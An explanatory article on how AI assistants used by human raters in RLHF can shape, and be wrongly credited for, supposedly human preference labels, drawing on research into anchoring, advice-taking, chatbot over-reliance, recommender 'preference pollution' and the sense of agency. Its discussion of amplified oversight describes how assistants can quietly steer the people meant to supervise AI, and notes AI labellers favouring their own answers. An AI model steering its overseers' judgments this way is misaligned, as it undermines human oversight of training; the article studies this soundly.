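# Misattributed authorship in human feedback when raters work with AI assistants

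## How human feedback trains AI models, and where AI assistants enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people judge favourably. People compare the model's outputs, a developer converts their choices into a numerical score, and further training makes the model more likely to produce outputs that score well. RLHF became widely known through the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) still describes it as the dominant technique for aligning language models after their initial training on large bodies of text.

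A rater is a person whose judgment of an AI output is used to train or evaluate a model. Raters increasingly work with an assistant, a second AI system that looks up evidence, criticises the outputs or proposes a judgment. The recorded judgment can look the same whether the rater or the assistant supplied its content. If the assistant supplied it but the rater is credited, either in the dataset or in the rater's own mind, its authorship is misattributed. How often this happens and how much it matters depend on what happens to a judgment after the rater submits it.

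### From a comparison to a trained model

After its first stage of training, a language model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produces George W. Bush's name, then drifts to the governor of Florida and scraps of web text. A model with further training, including RLHF, answers in two sentences and stops.

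Lambert divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow instructions, then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against that reward model.

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen while on tablets for high blood pressure, and the model generates two answers. Answer A says briefly that an occasional dose is fine for most people and that a pharmacist can advise if the pain continues. Answer B is longer, lists possible interactions and tells the user to speak to a doctor before taking any. A rater prefers A and clicks it. The developer stores the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

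Much of the rater's judgment has already been lost at this point. Some interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer one answer. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, but the developers reduced those grades to a win or loss before training the reward model. If several raters judged the same pair, the developer also has to combine their votes, for instance by majority rule. Coyne counts this as a separate step.

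The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for any answer. To get from wins and losses to numbers, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of their difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

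If 60 percent of raters prefer A, the reward difference is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. An even split gives a difference of zero, and a 90 percent preference gives about 2.2. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, as Lambert points out, so a reward has meaning only relative to another reward.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the stored choices as probable as possible. Each stored pair adds a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. If A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's, a record of "A" adds a penalty of 0.51 and a record of "B" adds 0.92. Reducing the penalty for a record of "B" raises B's reward relative to A's, and the size of this effect is the same whatever led the rater to click B, because the formula has no term for the rater's reasons.

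In the last step, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. The reward model scores answers that no rater saw, so one rater's choice about ibuprofen slightly affects how the finished model handles other questions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production teams keep updating their preference data and reward models, so the process runs more than once. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same kind of comparison labels.

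### Why raters get AI help

This assumes that the rater can tell which answer is better. An attentive layperson might manage that for a question about ibuprofen, but probably not for a long proof or a large software change. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that human raters are fast becoming the weakest part of the process. They note that outputs are growing longer and more complex, raters work under time pressure, and training then builds their errors into the model. The particular danger is that raters reward work that only looks good.

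*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates Google DeepMind's proposal for AI-assisted feedback with an AI that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need so long to check one contract that a single label would be prohibitively expensive. But a second AI could look for flaws and point out a few suspect lines, which a person could judge quickly.

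Methods of this kind, which use AI to help people supervise outputs too hard for them to judge alone, are generally called scalable oversight. Google DeepMind's researchers prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean covering a very large number of outputs. Shah and colleagues aim for feedback as good as the rater would give if they understood every reason behind the AI's output and could reflect on it without limit.

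Another, more ordinary motive is that help can produce better training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* while building reward models at the company Skywork AI. The same raters labelled three comparable sets of answer pairs under different conditions, and the researchers used each set to improve a reward model that began with an average benchmark score of 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when raters saw only the conversation and the two answers. It rose to 72.1 when they also had a language model's notes on the type of task and the qualities of a good answer, and to 74.2 under the full protocol, which let them use search engines and leading chatbots.

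The smallest of those gains may not be real, since the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points in a check beforehand. The largest is hard to dismiss, although it comes from one round of labelling and from benchmarks that partly test correctness, where looking things up clearly helps. It is weaker evidence about questions of taste. Still, those figures give a developer a good reason to provide raters with tools.

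Many developers use a model instead of human raters to label much of their data, which costs far less. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, whereas AI labels have little noise and a lot of bias. People disagree and make different mistakes, while a model consistently favours the same kinds of answer, sometimes including its own. Human data is therefore valuable, and Lambert reports that companies often regard it as a major technical advantage. An assisted label, which a rater records with the assistant's output in view, falls somewhere between the two. If it carries the assistant's bias but is listed in the dataset as human, the buyer has paid for a human judgement that may not be independent of the assistant.

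### How much of the answer the assistant supplies

Assistance ranges from a list of links to a completed form. The table orders the main types by how much of the answer they supply, using the ibuprofen comparison as the example.

| Form of help | What the rater sees | What the rater still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Links and snippets about ibuprofen and blood pressure | Find what matters, weigh it, decide |
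| Selected evidence | Two quoted sentences from a drug leaflet | Weigh them, decide |
| Critique | A note that answer A omits an interaction with some blood-pressure drugs | Check the complaint, look for faults in B, decide |
| Two opposed arguments | A case for A beside a case for B | Judge which case holds up |
| Suggested verdict | "B is better", perhaps with a confidence figure | Accept or reject it |
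| Pre-filled label | B already selected | Change it or leave it |

The middle of this order is approximate. Two opposed arguments give the rater more material than a single critique does, but they leave the choice open, whereas a critique that lists only A's faults steers the rater away from A. The method with opposed arguments is usually called debate, and in it two AI agents argue in front of a less capable judge. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a paper on data for testing oversight methods, treats both debate and critique as central techniques.

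In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking assistant that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, gave a verdict and attached a confidence score. They could cut off its output after almost any of these steps. Different groups of raters saw different parts of the output, and one group saw two full write-ups that argued for opposite verdicts. These distinctions matter because "AI assistance" is otherwise too broad a term to measure. When the assistant was wrong, the more leading versions misled raters more. Shah and colleagues similarly worry about a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer by the assistant and then always defers to it.

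At the far end of the table, the rater's job changes from judging to reviewing. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 raters labelled items with or without suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions adopted them often enough to shift the overall distribution of labels towards the model's. Shi and colleagues went further with a system that split each task into parts, filled in the parts on which the model was confident and left the rest to the rater. The aim was to save human effort for the hard parts. Raters could edit every answer, but on a set of questions about cultural facts, the system filled in 96 percent of the parts and left no blanks in 86.5 percent of sessions.

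In hybridization, by contrast, humans and AI raters label items separately, and a rule combines their labels or decides which source to trust for each item. For example, the rule might send people only the items on which the AI is unsure. As long as the human raters have no assistant, it stays clear which judgments came from people and which from the AI.

### Help that raters find for themselves

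Developers can also receive AI-assisted labels when they don't allow raters to use AI. In September 2026, 404 Media reported that multiple contractors who worked on improving OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do that work (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). Thousands of contractors assessed users' prompts and chatbot responses and were not allowed to use AI, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) adds that the internal rules ban ChatGPT, the writing tool Grammarly and even AI detectors. The dismissals show that the practice exists, but not how many labels it affected.

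Better numbers exist for a related kind of work, in which paid online workers write free-text answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had run such studies. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed AI-generated responses in their data. Most of the 44 excluded or flagged these responses, but six kept some without any special treatment. Workers probably use AI more often than researchers notice. The survey cites earlier work in which about a third of workers used language models or admitted to doing so.

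Those figures do not apply directly to RLHF comparisons. Workers gain more from using a chatbot to write a paragraph than to choose between A and B. But AI use is harder to detect in a comparison, because researchers in the survey most often recognised it by writing style and suspiciously fast completion, and clicking A or B produces no writing to examine.

### Influence, and two kinds of misattribution

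If the rater in the ibuprofen case has an AI assistant, the rater reads both answers and leans toward A, as before. The assistant then criticizes answer A for not mentioning that ibuprofen can weaken some blood-pressure drugs and strain the kidneys. The rater thinks it over and records B.

Three things may have happened here. Influence means that the assistant changed the judgment, and the rater would have recorded A without the critique. Misattribution by the rater means that the rater believes they reached B themselves, although the assistant supplied it. Misattribution by the record means that the dataset stores the assistant's B as a human preference, with no sign that an assistant took part.

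An assistant's influence on a rater is not necessarily a problem. If the rater looks up the interaction, finds that the critique is right and decides that the omission matters more than A's clarity, scalable oversight has worked as intended, and the judgment can fairly be called the rater's own. If the rater switches because the critique sounded expert, the assistant has in effect made the judgment. Most real cases probably fall between these two, and the stored label is B in every case.

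The dataset can misrepresent where a judgment came from even when the rater knows its source. Suppose the rater in the ibuprofen case tells a colleague, "I'd have said A, but I followed the critique and picked B." The rater has attributed the choice correctly, but the dataset still records a human vote for B. The same is true when a contractor secretly pastes the task into a chatbot and copies its verdict.

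The Skywork protocol openly let raters consult leading chatbots, though it forbade them to rely on the chatbots completely and required them to have a language model run any code whose correctness was in question. Liu and colleagues write that "we still consider this process 'human annotation,'" because the rater remains responsible for the final judgment. That reasoning is persuasive for code, because whether a program runs is a fact and it hardly matters who ran it. It is weaker where two answers differ in tone or emphasis and the chatbot's opinion decides the rater's choice. Both kinds of label go into the same "gold" set, which the team used to choose between versions of the reward model and as worked examples for language models that labelled many more pairs. Any chatbot influence on the gold labels could spread through both uses while being attributed to humans.

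The reverse is also possible. A platform might log every critique it displays, so the record is accurate, while the rater sincerely believes the critiques made no difference.

Each of the three needs different evidence. To check the record, someone has to compare the dataset's fields with how the raters worked. To find out what raters believe about their own judgments, researchers have to ask them. Influence is harder to establish because it depends on what the rater would have recorded without the assistant. Measuring it requires either an answer recorded before the rater saw the critique or a comparison group that never saw one. In the ibuprofen case, nobody recorded that the rater first leaned toward A.

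## How a suggestion changes a person's judgment

A suggestion can change a person's estimate even when it carries no information. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group whose number was 10, and 45 percent in the group whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

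Tversky and Kahneman used the term anchoring for the pull of a previously seen value on a later judgment. They proposed that people start from the anchor, adjust in the right direction and stop too soon. They found the same pattern when people supplied their own starting point. Students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upward, but by far too little, since the answer is 40,320.

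The main rival explanation is that the anchor brings certain facts to mind. To decide whether Africa's share is above or below 65 percent, a person has to consider 65 percent as a possible answer, and may think of how many countries the continent has. Someone given the number 10 may think of all the countries elsewhere. Each then makes an estimate from a true but one-sided set of facts.

If raters merely stop adjusting too soon, more effort should help. But if the suggestion determines which evidence comes to mind, a rater who thinks longer may just collect more evidence for it. Paying people for accuracy didn't help, which fits the second explanation a little better, although they may have tried harder and lacked the knowledge to get closer. An assistant's critique doesn't need to influence what a rater remembers, because it shows the rater one-sided evidence directly.

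The evidence for anchoring, in which a number people have seen pulls their own estimate toward it, has held up well. Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which stayed large after correction for publication bias. The effect shrank or vanished when the number was incidental and people had no reason to compare it with their answer. A rater has to accept or reject a suggested verdict, so the verdict is not incidental. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found a moderate effect on the prices people would pay or accept, smaller than early experiments had reported.

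Experience does not protect people much from the influence of a suggestion. The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* describes a 2001 finding by Englich and Mussweiler that trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience were susceptible to sentencing demands. Developers also cannot easily screen out susceptible raters. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues base the title's conclusion on more than 50,000 anchored estimates.

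A prosecutor has read the file, so a judge who moves toward the prosecutor's demand may be learning something, unlike a person who moves toward a number from a wheel of fortune.

### How far people move toward advice

Research on advice usually has people answer twice. A participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's and then gives a final answer. Typical questions, according to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025), concern the calories in a food, the date of a historical event or the distance between two cities. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice:

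weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a rater scores an answer's accuracy at 40 out of 100, sees that the assistant gives it 80, and settles on 52. The rater has moved 12 of the 40 points toward the assistant's score, so the weight of advice is 0.3. A rater who ignores the assistant has a weight of 0, and one who adopts its score has a weight of 1.

That 0.3 is close to the weight people usually give advice. *Paying due heed to others' opinions* (Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio, 2019) cites about 30 percent as the usual figure. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey and colleagues, 2022) is a larger analysis, covering 129 datasets and 17,296 people. Participants moved 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested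 high quality. No other feature of the people or tasks independently predicted the overall weight. The way a developer describes an assistant to raters could therefore affect their labels, even if the assistant stays the same.

These averages don't show how individuals used the advice. People often keep their first answer (a weight of 0) or adopt the advice outright (a weight of 1), and one person of each kind gives an average of 0.5 although neither compromised. Raters choosing between answers A and B can't compromise, so the closest equivalent to weight of advice is the share who switch among those who first disagreed with the assistant. When the assistant agrees with a rater's first answer, the formula divides by zero and gives no result, even if the agreement makes the rater more certain.

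### When it makes sense to follow advice

A high weight of advice is not a sign of bias in itself. As Bailey and colleagues note, the average of several independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than a single one, because the errors partly cancel. If neither the rater nor the assistant errs systematically in one direction, and their errors are unrelated, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is:

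best weight on advice = V(rater) / (V(rater) + V(assistant))

Here V is the average squared error of the rater or the assistant. If both are equally accurate, the best weight on the assistant's suggestion is 0.5. If the assistant's typical error is half the rater's, its squared error is a quarter as large and the best weight rises to 0.8. By this standard, people who move 37 percent of the way toward an equally accurate adviser move too little.

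To weigh an assistant's suggestion against their own judgment, a rater has to know which is more accurate. In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze compare three strategies: averaging the two estimates, choosing whichever seems better, and weighting them unequally. Earlier work had found that averaging beat choosing in most situations. A correct weighting can't do worse than either, but raters rarely have a reliable record of the assistant's errors to base it on.

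Moving toward an assistant's suggestion can be sensible for each rater and still bad for the dataset. Suppose 100 raters score the same answer, and each is typically 10 points off, with errors unrelated to the other raters' errors. Their average will typically be about 1 point off. Now suppose they all see the same score from an assistant that is also typically 10 points off, and each moves halfway toward it. Each rater's typical error falls from 10 points to about 7, but the error of their average rises from about 1 point to about 5, because every score now includes half of the assistant's error. Real raters share some mistakes to begin with, so the contrast would be less stark in practice, but adding more raters would not remove the part of the error that comes from the assistant.

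To test whether people check advice or just accept it, researchers need items on which the adviser is wrong and a comparison group that answers those items without the adviser. If people do worse on those items with the adviser than without it, they are over-relying on it. This can be reasonable, since someone whose adviser is right nine times out of ten does well to follow it every time if they can't tell when it is wrong. But that person then adds nothing to the adviser's answers, and the point of paying for a human label is to get something the AI did not supply.

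### When a chatbot gives the wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, preregistered their hypotheses and ran this test in three experiments with 1,372 participants. They used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question tends to draw a particular wrong answer. In the best-known item from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

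In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on each question and write whatever answer they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent if it was wrong.

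The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was always the intuitive one, and people working alone got 54.2 percent of the questions wrong, so many who agreed with the chatbot would probably have given the same answer without it. Accuracy is a better measure of its influence, so the table gives the percentage of correct answers in the first experiment and in the third, which tested the effect of incentives.

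| Condition | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Loss when wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 14.3 |
| Third experiment, no incentives | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 11.7 |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 18.7 |

The loss of 14.3 points when the chatbot was wrong includes the many questions on which participants did not use it. If access made no difference on those questions, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the questions where they did use it, which is clear over-reliance. Access still helped on average. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but participants with access got about 51 percent of their answers right, compared with 45.8 percent for those without. If people kept using it in the same way, access would have raised their average accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than roughly 36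 percent of the time.

Participants with the chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, against 65.3 for those without it. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every question, and they were as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. More confident answers were still somewhat more likely to be correct, but asking raters how sure they are would be a poor way to find the labels on which an assistant misled them.

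The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per question. When participants answered without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent, partly because the researchers counted unanswered questions as wrong. Participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it at nearly the same rate with the limit (72.3 percent) as without it (74.6 percent). The limit mainly made it harder for them to find the right answer after rejecting the wrong one. They did so in only 6.2 percent of such cases under the limit, compared with 19.7 percent in the pooled data from all three experiments. In the pooled data, participants adopted the chatbot's wrong answer in 73.2 percent of such cases.

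The effect of incentives is harder to interpret. In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent in the other group. Shaw and Nave reasonably count this as a reduction in surrender. However, incentives and feedback also made people much better at the questions without the chatbot, and as the table shows, the loss in accuracy from a wrong chatbot did not shrink. This comparison is rough because each participant answered only one question without the chatbot. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and a developer can't give a rater such feedback when the question is which of two answers has the better tone.

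People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. The rates may not apply to labelling, because these participants chose to open the chatbot, whereas raters often see a suggestion without asking for one.

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny and treat its judgment as their own. In an interview for Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave described a person who "adopts that decision as their own without recognizing the transfer has occurred". The experiments do not establish that people fail to recognize the transfer, because they recorded whether people opened the chatbot, what they answered and how confident they were, but not whose answer they thought it was. Someone who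 knowingly copied the chatbot because it seemed cleverer would look the same in the data. The Wharton article acknowledges that deferring may be entirely rational where AI is more accurate.

### Ratings with no right answer

It is easy to tell when an answer to the bat-and-ball problem is wrong, but many of the comparisons used in RLHF are closer to questions of taste, where nobody can say which of the assistant's suggestions were wrong. Researchers can still measure the assistant's influence by varying its suggestion at random and checking whether people's opinions shift with it.

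In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested whether recommender systems, which predict how much a user will like a film or a product, influence the user's own rating. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of five stars. Some saw a made-up prediction that they would give it 1.5 stars, and others a made-up prediction of 4.5. Viewers who saw the high prediction before watching gave the episode 3.48 stars on average, and those who saw the low one gave it 2.78. Without any prediction, the average was 3.22.

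The gap was about as large when viewers saw the number after the episode, so the number probably affected how they turned their experience into a rating more than the experience itself. When the message described the system as tentative and early-stage, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars, too small to distinguish from chance. Pure anchoring can occur even with a number from a wheel of fortune, which has no credibility, so an effect that shrinks when the source seems less credible looks more like advice-taking. Still, it is hard to justify following the advice here on the grounds that the system is better informed. A prediction might help viewers decide what three stars should mean, but they hardly need one to know how much they enjoyed something they have just watched.

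A second experiment raised or lowered a real recommender's predictions by 1.5 stars, and ratings again differed clearly between the two groups. The unaltered predictions had no detectable effect on average. In the third, 61 people rated jokes next to predictions that the researchers had shifted by between −1.5 and +1.5 stars. Ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for each star of shift, roughly in proportion over the whole range. That is close to the 37 percent in the advice studies, although people here did not give a first answer before seeing the prediction.

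Later work extended the finding to how much people will pay. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022), a review of this research, reports that raising a displayed rating by one star increased what people would pay for a song by almost 20 percent, even though they had to listen to a sample first. Lists of recommended items without ratings produced no detectable shift in later opinions. A recommendation alone therefore seems to influence people much less than a displayed rating.

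The ratings then become training data for the recommender, usually on the assumption that they are independent of its predictions. If a user would rate a joke 3 stars alone and the system predicts 4.5, a pull of 0.35 per star leads the user to record about 3.5. The system was wrong by 1.5 stars, but the data show an error of only about 1. The system therefore looks more accurate than it is, and training corrects it less. Adomavicius and colleagues call the shift in ratings "preference pollution". It is an early example of a system shaping the feedback it learns from.

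The effects over many rounds are less certain, because the evidence comes from simulation. Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2022), in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance*, fed biased ratings back into a simulated recommender and found that large biases did disproportionately more harm to the relevance and variety of what users consumed. The harm was greatest for less popular and less distinctive items. Deliberately altering the predictions for a few items, even briefly, made the harm considerably worse and had lasting effects on what users consumed.

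## What makes an action or a judgment feel like one's own

The participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments often adopted a chatbot's wrong answers, but nobody asked them whose answers they thought they were giving. Psychologists have studied a related question for decades with much simpler acts, such as pressing a key or stopping a cursor. They call the experience of causing an action and its effects the sense of agency. In many of their experiments, another person or a machine does part of the work, and the researchers ask participants how much of it was theirs.

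### Three cues to authorship

Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), proposed that people infer that they caused an act rather than perceiving it directly, just as they infer that one billiard ball set another moving. They illustrated this with a tree on a windless day. Someone looking at a branch thinks it is about to move, and it moves. If this happened twice, the person would probably start to feel that they were somehow moving the branch.

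Three things could spoil the person's impression of having moved the branch by thinking about it. If the branch moved before the person thought of it, the thought would be a reaction, so the thought has to come shortly before the movement (priority). If something other than the branch moved, the thought would be irrelevant, so it has to match what happens (consistency). If a lumberjack was visibly shaking the tree, the person would credit the lumberjack, so there must be no obvious rival cause (exclusivity). According to the theory, people rely on much the same cues to judge whether they moved their own arms and legs.

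Wegner and Wheatley could only guess how soon before an act a thought must come for the act to feel like one's own. One estimate was about three seconds, roughly how long people see an ambiguous drawing one way before it flips. Another was 30 seconds, the longest people can hold an item in memory without rehearsing it. On either estimate, a plan made last week adds to the feeling only if it comes back to mind just before the act.

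If the theory is right, people should claim acts they did not perform when the cues suggest that they did, and disown their own acts when someone or something else could plausibly have caused them.

### The "I Spy" experiment

To test whether people claim acts they did not perform, Wegner and Wheatley paired each of 51 students with a confederate, a member of the research team who posed as another student. Both rested their fingertips on a small board on top of a computer mouse and moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 toys. About every 30 seconds, music played as a cue to stop. Each then marked a line that ran from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the researchers converted the mark to a percentage.

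The student also heard words through headphones, supposedly as a mild distraction. On most trials the confederate let the student choose where to stop. On four trials the confederate followed secret instructions and forced the cursor to stop on a particular toy, such as a swan. The student heard the toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the forced stop, or 1 second after it.

On average, students rated the forced stops 52 percent intended and the free ones 56 percent. They rated forced stops higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came much earlier or too late. In *Agency, authorship, and illusion* (2005), the philosopher Eddy Nahmias gives these ratings as about 60 percent and 45 percent. The words do not seem to have drawn the students' hands toward the toys. On free trials, the cursor stopped an average of 7.6 centimetres from a toy when the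 student had just heard its name, and 7.8 centimetres from it when the word named something not in the picture.

The data are limited because the confederate often failed to force the stop. Each timing had usable ratings from only 27 to 40 students, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four timings. Nahmias also objects that a rise from 45 to 60 percent falls well short of a feeling that one made the stop oneself.

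Robert Reimer, in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis* (2020), doubts that there was any illusion about intentions. Both people had their hands on the mouse and were responding to each other's pushes, so students may have thought the question was about how much their own hand contributed. A rating near 50 percent would then be a sensible guess about a shared movement. This explains the averages well, including why even free stops scored only 56 percent, but it is less clear why a word's timing would change such a guess. Students said afterwards that they had often searched the picture for the toy they heard named, so a stop on that toy may have felt like the end of their search.

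Nahmias's more general objection is that the three cues are neither enough for a sense of agency nor always necessary. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a woman who had lost the sense of her body's position and learned to guide her movements by sight. Her intentions came before her movements and matched them, and there was no rival cause, yet she felt disembodied. Musicians feel that they are the ones playing a practised piece, even though they don't have a separate thought before each note. Nahmias accepts that the cues contribute to the feeling of agency, and adds in a footnote that they are more likely to be sufficient for mental acts such as calculating or deciding, which produce no bodily sensations. A rater's choice between two answers is also a mental act, so the cues may be more likely to suffice there.

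Wegner argues that conscious will is always an illusion. Nahmias replies that occasional errors can't establish this, just as a hologram of an orange doesn't show that nobody ever sees a real one. The argument about human feedback needs only the weaker claim that people sometimes misjudge their own part.

### Crediting someone else with one's own answers

The clearest cases of people disowning their own acts come from facilitated communication, a technique the teacher Rosemary Crossley devised for people with autism, cerebral palsy and other conditions that limit speech. A helper steadies the person's hand at a keyboard and tries not to influence what they type. People who had never spoken seemed to write sentences and even long reports.

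Researchers played different questions to the helper and the client through headphones, and the answers matched the helper's questions. Clients who saw an object while the helper was absent could not describe it in a later session. The messages came largely from the helpers, most of whom sincerely credited the client. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, in *Clever Hands* (2003), think it unlikely that the hundreds of helpers who reported this impression were lying.

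A laboratory experiment recreated part of the situation. Nineteen students each placed two fingers on keys for "yes" and "no", and a confederate acting as their partner rested two fingers on top. The students were asked to sense which key their partner wanted to press, not to answer the questions themselves. The confederate wore headphones but heard no questions. The students still got 87 percent of the easy questions right, such as whether a year has 15 months. They attributed about 36 percent of the influence on the answers to their partner, and none of them put it at zero.

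Some of that credit probably came from the set-up. The experimenter had described the technique as effective, and the response scale, which ran from "100% You" to "100% Other Person", encouraged answers in between. In a follow-up with 66 students that tested the role of belief, those who first watched a film promoting facilitated communication gave their partner 41 percent of the credit, compared with 24 percent among those who watched a film debunking it. Believers were also more likely to report a pulse from the partner's finger just before they responded. The films had no detectable effect on how many questions students got right.

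This differs from the research on advice. In Bailey and colleagues' analysis, a better description of the adviser led people to follow the advice more closely, whereas in Wegner and colleagues' experiment, a better description of the technique changed who got the credit but not the answers. Across three experiments, the share of easy questions a student got right was almost unrelated to how much credit the partner received. This evidence is weaker than it looks because nearly everyone did well on the easy questions, leaving little variation to correlate. Still, it suggests that a rater's account of how much an assistant mattered could be a poor guide to how much it changed the label.

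### Feeling and judging

*From Freedom From to Freedom To* (Bonicalzi and Haggard, 2019) describes a soldier in a firing squad who may not know whether his rifle held a bullet or a blank, but knows whether he pulled the trigger. A rater similarly knows that they clicked B, but may be unsure whether the opinion behind the click was their own.

Researchers separate the feeling of agency from the judgment of agency. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes the feeling as a low-level sense of being the agent, which people have without reflecting on it. The judgment is what people conclude when they consider who did something.

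Wegner's theory fits the judgment of authorship better than the feeling of it. Its main rival, the comparator model, is based on how the brain controls movement. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* explains that the motor system compares the intended state with feedback from the body and corrects any mismatch. When a movement turns out as predicted, it feels like one's own. According to Limerick and colleagues, researchers increasingly think they don't have to choose between the two theories. People seem to combine signals from the body with clues from the situation and give more weight to whichever is more reliable.

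The body's signals are excellent evidence about whose finger clicked the mouse, but not about where the reason for the click came from. If a rater ever asks whose judgment a label was, the answer probably depends on the kind of clues that Wegner described.

### What intentional binding measures

Because people's reports about their own agency can be biased, researchers have looked for an indirect measure. In a typical experiment, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and says when each happened. The two events seem closer together than they were if the press was voluntary, and further apart than they were if it was involuntary. The shortening after a voluntary press is called intentional binding, and many researchers use it to measure the feeling of agency.

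Bonicalzi and Haggard give reasons for and against this use. Binding changes with several factors that also change how much agency people report, such as whether they had several options or were obeying an order. But many things affect the perception of time, and a person could show strong binding while reporting little control. Some experiments also found a similar pattern when one event physically caused another and nobody intended anything. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes one in which people only watched a virtual copy of their own arm press a button, and the interval still seemed shorter. Binding may therefore depend mainly on how predictably one event follows another.

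### When a machine does part of the work

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both binding and direct ratings to study automation. Thirteen people at a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft. When another plane blocked the route, avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, entering it and pressing a button to engage it. The table shows who or what performed each step in the four settings. The last column adds the nearest equivalent in labelling, which was not part of the experiment.

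| Chooses the heading | Enters it | Presses the button | Nearest labelling task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Person | Unassisted label |
| Computer | Person | Person | Suggested verdict that the rater enters |
| Computer | Computer | Person | Pre-filled label that the rater submits |
| Computer | Computer | Computer | Label made by an AI alone |

With each step toward full automation, participants judged the delay between the command and its result to be longer, which indicates weaker binding. They also rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre lower, on a scale from 0 to 3. In three of the settings, they finished with the same button press, and only the earlier stages differed. By analogy, a rater who submits a pre-filled label should feel less responsible for it than one who worked out the answer, even though both end with the same click.

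The binding results call for some caution. Under full automation, participants had no button press to time, so they judged the delay from a light and a sound instead. The effect also disappeared at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds. The ratings are easier to interpret, although each person gave only one per setting.

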